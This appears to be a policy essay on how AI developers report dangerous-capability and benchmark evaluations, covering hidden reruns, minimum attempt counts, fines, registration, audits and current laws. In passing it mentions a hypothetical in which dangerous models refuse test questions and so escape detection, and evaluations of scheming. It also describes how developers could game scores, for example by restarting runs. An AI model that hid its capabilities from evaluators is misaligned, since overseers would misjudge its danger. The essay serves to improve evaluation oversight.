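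Making the testing process visible can discourage testing, just as a duty to disclose can. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models a sender who chooses what evidence to gather and then whether to pay to have it certified. The sender in effect gathers none if the receiver can watch the evidence being gathered. When the receiver can't watch, the sender is tempted to look for good news in secret, and the receiver benefits as long as gathering and certifying evidence are cheap enough. A public record of every attempt could therefore discourage testing unless some testing is compulsory.

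#### Reasons to test anyway

A duty to disclose can reduce testing without ending it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm has its own cost of learning how harmful its product is. Firms test less when they must disclose the result, but some still test because knowing the risk helps them set a better price. If demand is linear, this knowledge is worth half as much to the firm as to society. Mandatory disclosure may leave society better or worse off, because buyers see all the results but firms produce fewer. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its research into side effects because it would have to publish everything it found.

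This incentive is probably weaker for AI developers. A customer who uses a model to write software loses nothing if someone else uses it to make a weapon, so the risk has little effect on what that customer will pay.

Liability could provide a stronger incentive. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, because consumers no longer need to know the risk. Firms still benefit from knowing it, since they pay for the harm.

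Suppose an attempt costs $9,500, the price quoted earlier for PaperBench, and the developer can add safeguards if it finds the capability. After 26 attempts that do not reveal the capability, the chance that the next one will is about 0.5%. The developer will pay for a 27th attempt if releasing a dangerous model unknowingly would cost it at least $1.9 million more than the safeguards. A large laboratory might well face damages of that size. But a start-up with $500,000 in assets can lose only that amount, which is too little to justify even the first attempt. Liability therefore gives small developers the least incentive to test, and it works only if a court can trace the harm to the model.

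### Requiring a minimum number of attempts

A more direct solution is to require testing as well as reporting. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would be the right policy if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test. The existing US requirements they mention are narrow. Bicycle manufacturers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

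For a reader who starts at a 30% chance of danger and wants it below 10%, the minimum n is the smallest number that satisfies

0.3 × 0.95^n / (0.3 × 0.95^n + 0.7) < 0.1.

If approval requires 27 clean attempts, a developer that wants approval can no longer protect itself by testing less. A quarter of dangerous models will still pass this test by luck, and a reader who wants that chance below 1% needs 74 clean attempts.

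A reader that can refuse untested models does not need a separate law, because it can announce that it will reject any model without 27 clean attempts and a complete record. The legal minimum matters most where developers can release a model without permission, or where readers would accept it untested.

#### Attempts that could find something

A developer can meet a minimum number of attempts with few resources by making weak ones. The important factor is *elicitation*, the work of drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or a larger token budget. Better elicitation raises q.

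| Chance that an attempt exposes a dangerous model (q) | Clean attempts needed to get below 10% | Chance of danger after 27 clean attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 13 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 27 | 9.7% |
| 2% | 67 | 19.9% |
| 1% | 135 | 24.6% |

If the reader assumes that each attempt has a 5% chance (q) of exposing a dangerous model, but the developer's attempts are weak enough to lower q to 1%, a record that seems to bring the probability that the model is dangerous below 10% leaves it near 25%. Getting below 10% takes 27 attempts when q is 5% but 7 when q is 20%, so the stronger attempts use less compute in total as long as each uses less than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as much.

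In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude that sellers who choose their own tests will tend to use simple pass-or-fail certificates. In these markets too, a social planner could make the market better informed and reduce spending on wasteful testing by raising the standard for certification.

More attempts cannot rule out danger if the method can never expose some dangerous models. Suppose half of the dangerous models always refuse the test questions, although a determined user could get around the refusals. Even after an unlimited number of clean attempts, there would still be a 17.6% chance that the model is dangerous. The tester needs a different method, such as testing a version of the model without trained refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that reporting only results with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone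 bypassed them.

### What developers report about their efforts

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked three developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against the STREAM standard. The authors chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed published that spring. Two analysts independently assessed most of the evaluations, and all three authors settled disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

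At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the reports covered individual tests much less completely. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report described elicitation in full or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's abilities.

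This does not mean that their effort was small. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developers may have withheld details that could help attackers or competitors, and recommend giving those details to an independent party that can publicly confirm the quality of the work. Without that confirmation, a reader can't tell whether q was closer to 1% or 20%, and so can't judge how reassuring a low score is.

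The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model had to choose one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had published its report before SecureBio published that recommendation, so its choice of format is not evidence that it tried to hide the improvement.

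Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added results from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The comparison flatters the model on the virology test, where the experts took the harder version.)

#### Evidence since the comparison

Later documents describe more of the conditions that affect elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, included a November 2025 summary of an Anthropic system card in its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The summary lists tools, extended reasoning and "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests, among the details disclosed. The institute also grades companies, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation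 in tests of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with strong external testing.

Some of that external testing covers biology. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the knowledge tests, but the results on longer agent tasks were less conclusive. For a later model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the expected release version and for a copy without learned refusals. It also states that the model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so readers can see that this figure may not be the model's upper limit.

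The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model assessed under Meta's safety framework, includes tests with and without tools but warns that good tools may mask differences between models. This is a problem for tracking progress from one model to the next, but the result with the best tools is still the one to use when trying to rule out danger.

These documents cover individual models or give broad grades to companies. Unlike the 2025 comparison, they don't score several developers' biological tests on the same detailed criteria, so they can't show how much reporting has improved across the industry.

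### Who pays for the minimum

At $9,500 per attempt, 27 attempts cost $256,500. A laboratory that can train a frontier model would barely notice this expense, but a university group that struggles to pay for one attempt could not afford it. Because the requirement is the same for everyone, it burdens small developers most.

A developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous has a 78% chance of completing all 27 attempts without the capability appearing. It will make 23.4 attempts on average, because it can stop as soon as the capability appears. The tests are therefore worth paying for only if release is worth at least 30 times the price of an attempt, or about $287,000. Below that value, the minimum keeps harmless models off the market along with dangerous ones.

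Rather than exempting small companies, whose models can be just as dangerous, governments could pay for the tests. At the same price, 27 attempts for each of forty models would cost about $10 million. The US government already tests some models itself, and a public tester has no commercial reason to prefer a low score or to stop early. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

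Free tests would still need a limit on resubmissions. A dangerous model has a 25% chance of passing a test of 27 attempts. If its developer submitted four nearly identical variants and their results were independent, at least one would pass 68% of the time. The tester would have to count the attempts on earlier variants as evidence about later ones.

Independent organisations can also spread the cost of building a test over many developers. SecureBio does this kind of work and follows published principles based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But a tester that depends on developers for business may be tempted to go easy on them. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem with vehicle emissions inspectors, who can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Many local authorities respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. Similarly, an AI regulator could occasionally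 send testers a model with a known dangerous capability and check whether they find it.

Requiring fewer attempts for less capable models also reduces the burden. If a model's general abilities suggest a 20% chance of danger instead of 30%, the reader needs 16 clean attempts to bring that chance below 10%. At 5%, the reader needs none, but may still want occasional checks so that developers cannot count on avoiding them.

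General benchmarks are useful for setting this requirement because developers want to score well on them. A company that deliberately did badly on coding and science tests to avoid biological testing would also make its model harder to sell. General benchmarks work less well for specialised models. A model trained mainly on biological data could be poor at programming and general knowledge but still be dangerous, so the regulator would also have to consider its training data.

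## Can developers be made to report every attempt?

The College Board has a record of every SAT sitting, but readers of AI evaluations often have to rely on a single organisation's report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a developer's new score replaces its old one only if it is higher, and describes this as a model of how public reporting works.

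A rule that requires every score therefore needs either a reason for developers to comply or a way to catch those that don't.

### Why hiding a score should not pay

Economic theory gives a reason to expect full disclosure even without a rule. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that a seller who can prove a product's quality will do so, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

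Suppose four developers have scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, and everyone knows that each ran the evaluation exactly once. If all four stay silent, a reader will estimate each score at the average, 65, so the developers with 70 and 80 do better by publishing. The reader will then estimate the two remaining scores at 55, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The developer with 50 gains nothing by publishing, but readers can infer its score from its silence.

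The same logic applies to several attempts if the reader knows how many there were. A reader who knows about five runs and sees four scores can assume that the fifth was terrible, so the developer would do better to publish that score.

The argument fails when the number of attempts is unknown. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) showed that managers can hide bad news if investors think the managers may have no news. A developer that publishes one pass benefits from the same kind of doubt. Many developers have enough compute for only one attempt, so readers can't tell whether this one made others and hid them.

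In the running example, 440 of the 1,000 developers pass on their first attempt. Another 80 fail, rerun the evaluation and pass. If those 80 hide their failed attempts, the reader sees 520 identical records, of which 85% are honest. The reader does better to accept them all than to reject them all, since 68% come from strong developers. An all-score rule that nobody enforces therefore leads to the same decisions as max-score reporting.

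#### What applicants do when scores are optional

University admissions provide some evidence on voluntary disclosure. When a college makes test scores optional, the theory predicts that nearly everyone who has taken the test will submit a score. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that at one elite college, many high-achieving applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds withheld scores that would have helped them. For such applicants, submitting a score raised the chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%.

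The college took an applicant's background into account when judging scores, but many applicants apparently didn't realise how good their scores would look. Small developers could make the same mistake. A university group that scores 59 may not publish the result if it compares it with a large laboratory's 63, although a reader who knew that 63 was the best of twenty runs would think the two models about equal.

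### Convincing a reader who cannot count the attempts

Hidden attempts make a single pass less convincing, but a developer may still persuade the reader by publishing many passes. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) studied someone who gathers evidence in secret and can hide the unfavourable part. If each piece of evidence is reliable enough, many favourable results can convince the other side. If the person can show only a limited number of results, persuasion fails when the stakes are too high or too low.

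This example, which is not in the paper, applies the idea to developers. Suppose each attempt costs $9,500, acceptance is worth $100,000, and the developer can hide any number of failed attempts. A pass then costs a strong developer $11,875 on average (1.25 attempts) and a weak one $47,500 (five attempts). If the reader requires three passes, a strong developer would spend about $35,600 on average. A weak one would spend $142,500, which is more than acceptance is worth, so it will not try.

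If acceptance is worth $1 million, the reader must require 22 passes to keep weak developers out, and a strong developer must spend about $261,000. With full records, the reader could have learned a lot from one or two attempts. Henry (2009) calls this additional spending "the cost of proving your honesty" in the subtitle of *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*. A strong developer that can afford only one attempt cannot prove anything this way.

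In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) finds that the reader of test results can be better off when testing is hidden. In her model, the tester and the reader, who makes the decision, would agree if they knew the truth but weigh mistakes differently. A tester whose runs are all visible can stop as soon as the evidence is barely good enough, whereas a reader who can't see every run may be suspicious and insist on more evidence. Making attempts visible can therefore reduce how much testing developers do, as can the duty to report dangerous capabilities.

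### A chance of being caught

Suppose the law requires developers to report every attempt, and the reader counts only the first score. A developer that fails can hide the failure, rerun the evaluation and present the new score as its first. Let d be the chance that the authorities detect the hidden attempt and F the fine. This extension of the model by Kannan and colleagues is not in their paper. It assumes that the fine applies to any unreported attempt, whatever its result, and that a developer that is caught keeps its acceptance.

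For a weak developer, a hidden rerun is worthwhile if

(1 − α)V − c > dF.

For a strong developer, it is worthwhile if

αV − c > dF.

The expected fine, dF, works like an addition to the price of a rerun, so a moderate fine deters weak developers first.

If acceptance is worth $1 million and a rerun costs $9,500, a hidden rerun is worth $190,500 to a weak developer and $790,500 to a strong one, before any fine. The table shows how large the fine must be to deter each developer.

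| Chance of detection | Fine that deters weak developers | Fine that deters strong developers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.8 million | $15.8 million |
| 20% | $950,000 | $4.0 million |
| 50% | $380,000 | $1.6 million |
| 100% | $190,500 | $790,500 |

The reader's payoff is 0.184 if the fine deters nobody, 0.232 if it deters only weak developers and 0.200 if it deters everyone. These are the same payoffs as when the price of a rerun is low, medium and high, respectively.

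A moderate fine therefore leads to the most accurate decisions, but strong developers with large budgets keep their advantage over strong developers with small budgets by breaking the rule. Closing the gap requires a fine about four times as large, which makes the reader's decisions somewhat less accurate. As before, the gain in accuracy depends on developers knowing whether they are strong.

California's frontier AI law, discussed below, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the maximum fine applied to hidden attempts and developers had a 20% chance of being caught, it would be barely enough to deter weak developers competing for a $1 million prize. For a $10 million prize, a hidden rerun would be worth almost $2 million to a weak developer, so the maximum fine would not deter them even if they were certain to be caught.

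#### What the fine should punish

The rule should fine developers for any unreported attempt, even one that gains them nothing. If the fine applied only to developers that hid a fail and then published a pass, a developer whose rerun also failed could report both fails and pay nothing. Developers would then risk a fine only if the rerun passed, so the expected fine needed to deter weak developers would rise from $190,500 to $952,500.

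The fine should also increase with the number of hidden attempts. If one fine covers them all, a developer that has hidden one rerun can hide more at no additional risk. A weak developer with up to 19 reruns has a 99% chance of passing at least once, and the whole hidden series is worth about $939,000 to it after the cost of the runs. If each hidden attempt carried a separate fine, the developer would have to weigh the benefit of every further rerun against the risk of another fine.

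Very large fines can deter honest developers from submitting models if investigators make mistakes. Suppose investigators wrongly accuse 1% of honest developers of hiding an attempt. With a fine of $15.8 million, an honest developer faces an expected loss of $158,000, so a university group that values acceptance at $10,000 would not submit its model. Raising the chance of detection is safer than raising the fine, as long as it does not lead to more false accusations.

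#### Can outsiders detect inflated scores by repeating the evaluation?

An outsider could repeat the evaluation and check whether the published score is suspiciously high. This rarely catches a developer who ran the evaluation several times and reported only the best score, because an honest developer's single score can also be high by chance.

Suppose scores from single runs vary normally with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the outsider sets a limit that wrongly flags 5% of honest developers that ran the evaluation once. The outsider would then flag only about 17% of developers that published the best of five runs if it ran the evaluation once itself. Even if it ran the evaluation thousands of times to learn the model's true average exactly, it would flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of them.

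Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences can come from prompts, scaffolds or settings as well as from hidden attempts, so they are weak evidence of cheating. Investigators need records of the runs to catch hidden attempts reliably.

### What counts as an attempt

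In the model, everyone can recognise an attempt. A real rule has to define the term, because otherwise a developer can leave bad results unreported without technically hiding an attempt.

*Crashed runs* are the easiest to exploit. Servers fail and software has bugs, so a rule can't treat every unfinished run as a fail. But a developer could check the score halfway through a run and restart whenever it is below the model's usual average. If the noise in the two halves is equal and independent, the run it finally completes will score 0.85 points too high on average when σ is 1.5. Publishing the better of two complete runs gives the same gain, but restarting uses less compute, equivalent to 1.5 runs on average instead of two.

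The record should therefore begin when a run starts. A developer should be able to exclude a crashed run only for technical reasons it listed beforehand, and should still publish the partial score.

*Pilot runs* are necessary to find bugs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends starting with small runs and dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators use a handful of tasks to explore, typically 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings, and 20–30% only for the final result. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes.

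If pilots and the official run use separate tasks, a rule can leave pilots out of the official record. The drawback is that the final score is noisier. If only a quarter of a 500-task benchmark remains for the official run, the score's standard deviation rises from 1.5 points to about 3, assuming the tasks are independent. A developer then also gains twice as much from a hidden rerun.

*Checkpoints* are a harder case because a developer may score hundreds of them during training to see whether the model is improving. Under the definitions used here, these are attempts on variants, and publishing them all would make the scores that matter hard to find. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, suggests specifying in advance which tests will track progress and which will assess the final model. The developer can then run the progress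 tests as often as it likes and report every attempt on the final tests.

No rule can in practice ban rehearsals on look-alike tests, because a developer can always write similar questions. Rehearsals are also less harmful than hidden reruns, because luck in a rehearsal does not carry over to the official attempt on the same model. An unlucky developer therefore gains nothing by rehearsing again. Rehearsals do help well-resourced developers choose a variant and adapt their prompts to the test's format. This can raise their true average on the official test, an advantage that a reporting rule cannot remove.

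### Leaving the records with the benchmark's owner

The simplest solution is to have someone other than the developer record attempts. If a benchmark's tasks are secret and its owner runs every evaluation, the owner knows the number of attempts, just as the College Board knows how many times a student has taken the SAT. Arena also knows the number for its own ranking, because every vote passes through its site.

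The owner has to keep control of the tasks, because a developer that receives them for an official attempt can save a copy and rerun them privately. The owner could prevent this by running the model itself or by supplying new tasks for each attempt. Developers may be unwilling to hand over a model's weights. The owner can usually query the model through the developer's servers instead, but then it must trust the developer not to save the tasks.

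A benchmark owner that depends on developers for business may also be lenient, like the safety testers discussed earlier. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping a benchmark's tasks private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The simulation also hid how much weight each benchmark gave to each skill, so the result does not isolate the effect of hiding the tasks. The simulation is a way to generate hypotheses, and Dave and colleagues do not present it as a forecast.

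In medicine, an outside record has revealed selective publication. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the results of trials that drug companies run to get approval, including those the companies never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. About 94% of the published trials seemed to have succeeded, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

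### Registering attempts in advance

Journal readers do not have the FDA's files, so medicine also has public registration. Researchers enter a trial in a register before it begins, stating what they will measure. If no result appears later, anyone can see that it is missing. Readers can therefore count the attempts, provided that researchers register every trial.

The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004, editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered. A 2007 US law required many trials to post their results, generally within a year of completion.

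Compliance was poor at first. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) checked 323 articles published in 2008. Researchers had adequately registered only 45.5% of the trials, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 31% of those, the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one. Registration had made these changes visible but had not stopped journals from publishing them.

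Many trials also reported their results late or not at all. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that probably fell under the 2007 law. Only 13.4% had reported results within a year of completion, and 38.3% had done so at any time during the five-year study period.

The rates improved after regulations clarified the law. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials had reported on time and 63.8% had reported eventually. Sponsors that ran many trials were much more likely to comply than those that ran few.

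In the detection model, d was close to one for a registered trial, because anyone could look up whether its results were overdue. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the authorities had not fined anyone by the time of the 2020 study. This made F, and so the expected fine, effectively zero. The figures therefore do not show that registration fails when authorities enforce it.

Registration may still have changed what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. This drop would be expected if registration stopped researchers from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the data. But the comparison cannot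 separate the effect of registration from other changes over the same period, such as better standard treatment for the comparison group.

The difference in compliance between large and small sponsors could recur in AI, because a large laboratory can hire staff to keep the records. A duty to report every attempt is supposed to help small developers, but if they file late more often, readers may treat their missing results as bad news. A benchmark's owner could reduce the burden by supplying software that records every attempt automatically.

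#### Registering an AI evaluation

In the protocol by Carro and colleagues, the evaluator first sets its goals, chooses its methods and writes a plan. Before collecting the main data, it registers the plan by submitting it to a repository that records the date. It can run pilots and change the plan later, but must document the changes and explain any deviations in the final report.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small evaluation of a system for generating personalised content, went further. It fixed its data set, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test, limited the number of changes the researchers could make to the system, and kept all failed attempts.

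Registering an AI evaluation is less convincing than registering a clinical trial because a developer can run the whole evaluation before registering it. It can repeat a benchmark twenty times over a weekend, choose the settings that did best and register them as its plan. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration". They argue that public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that would make the earlier results useless. This works only if somebody reviews the plan and asks for changes that large.

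*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger solution for researchers who use language models to analyse data. These researchers can try different prompts and settings until they get the conclusion they want. Under the protocol, they register the analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They cannot have tested their settings on that model because it did not exist when they registered.

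Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where the correct answer was known. In one, a model looked for AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed were all written by people. In the other, it compared the calories in food diaries from two days, although there was no real difference on average. They tested 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the second.

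They also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first suitable model released afterwards.

A developer that wants to evaluate a model it already has can register the model, its settings and the number of attempts before the tasks exist. If the benchmark's owner then writes or draws new tasks, any earlier runs will have been on different ones. The developer could still rerun the new tasks in secret, so registration works best when the owner also controls access to them.

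#### Audits

For benchmarks that anyone can download, an auditor would have to check the developer's own records. A full evaluation leaves traces in computing logs, bills and stored outputs, which the auditor could compare with the published list of attempts. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

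The auditor could visit only a random sample of developers. If it audited one in five and found 80% of the hidden attempts at those developers, d would be 16%. With a prize of $1 million and a rerun that costs $9,500, a fine of $1.2 million would deter weak developers and a fine of $4.9 million would deter all developers.

Finding 80% may be optimistic. A large laboratory constantly runs models for research, training and customers, and a benchmark run can look like any of these. The developer could also run the tasks in small batches or pay another company to run them. A university group that rents one server would find it much harder to hide an attempt, so the same audit could catch small developers cheating more often than large ones.

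### What current standards and laws require

Several standards and laws now cover how developers report evaluations. Their wording determines whether a developer that complies could still leave out an attempt.

#### Voluntary standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to requiring developers to report how many runs they made. One item on its summary checklist is whether a report specifies "the number of evaluation runs conducted". But the detailed criterion requires only the number "included for the statistics reported". A developer that made twenty runs and averaged the best ten could report the number as ten. The standard encourages but does not require a plot of results over all runs. It also calls for developers to state what evidence would have contradicted their conclusions and whether they registered these conditions in advance.

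The protocol by Carro and colleagues requires evaluators to "document and explain any deviations from the pre-registered plan". An attempt that was not in the plan would be a deviation. But the registration can be "private or public", so an outside reader may not be able to compare the plan with the report.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the "number of trials per test item" mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

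More trials per item would give readers a better estimate, but they still wouldn't know how many times the developer attempted the whole evaluation. A developer could run every item five times, dislike the result, and run every item five times again. A report of either run would correctly state five trials per item.

The International Network's guide, completed in July 2026, is more explicit about discarded work. Evaluators should record "which settings were tried, which were discarded", and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. The guide also calls advance registration best practice. These records would help an auditor a great deal. But the guide addresses outside evaluators, not developers, and largely leaves tests of agents, which are among the noisiest evaluations, to other documents.

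*Evaluation Cards* and the related project Every Eval Ever organise results that someone has already reported. Every Eval Ever is a common format and public collection for evaluation data, down to individual answers. It also records whether the developer or an outsider did the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* combines this information with descriptions of the benchmarks and models.

Reuel and colleagues call their format "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", since developers have often ignored long forms. They leave pilot runs and commitments made before a run to registration systems. A common format would make a complete list of attempts easier to read, but it would not reveal attempts that nobody submits.

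#### Laws and the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its appendix on model evaluations requires them to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", in the International Network's summary. None of these terms specifies how many attempts a developer must disclose. A developer could argue that the reproducibility requirement discourages publishing a lucky score, but a score can be reproducible within its margin of error even if the developer discarded several others.

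California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of "the results of those assessments" when they release a new model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks. A company that ran a biological test twenty times and reported only the lowest score might violate that prohibition, but the duty to summarise results does not explicitly include the number of attempts.

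The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required developers to keep a record of the "specific tests and test results" used in their safety assessments, in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. A developer could still omit a discarded run by saying it had not used that run in its assessment. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

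| Standard or law | Relevant requirement | What a developer could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Number of runs "included for the statistics reported" | Runs it excluded from the statistics |
| Carro and colleagues | Explain deviations from the registered plan | Runs made before registration |
| NIST draft, as quoted by Princeton University | Considers "number of trials per test item" | Earlier complete attempts |
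| International Network | Keep records of discarded settings | Publication of those records |
| *Evaluation Cards* and Every Eval Ever | Common format for reported results | Results that nobody submits |
| EU code of practice | Valid and reproducible evaluations | Discarded attempts, if the reported result can be reproduced |
| California's law | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The number of attempts behind a result |
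| New York's act, as passed in June 2025 | Records of tests and results used in assessments | Runs it did not use |

The EU code and the two state laws concern serious risks from the most powerful models, so a customer comparing coding benchmarks has to rely on the voluntary standards.

Developers often leave out even simpler information. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the measurements in their collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same measurement, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

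A standard would need little new wording to require a count of attempts. It could require each developer to report how many attempts it started on the final test after settling its plan, give every score, and explain each exclusion. A developer with one attempt would have to write only one line.
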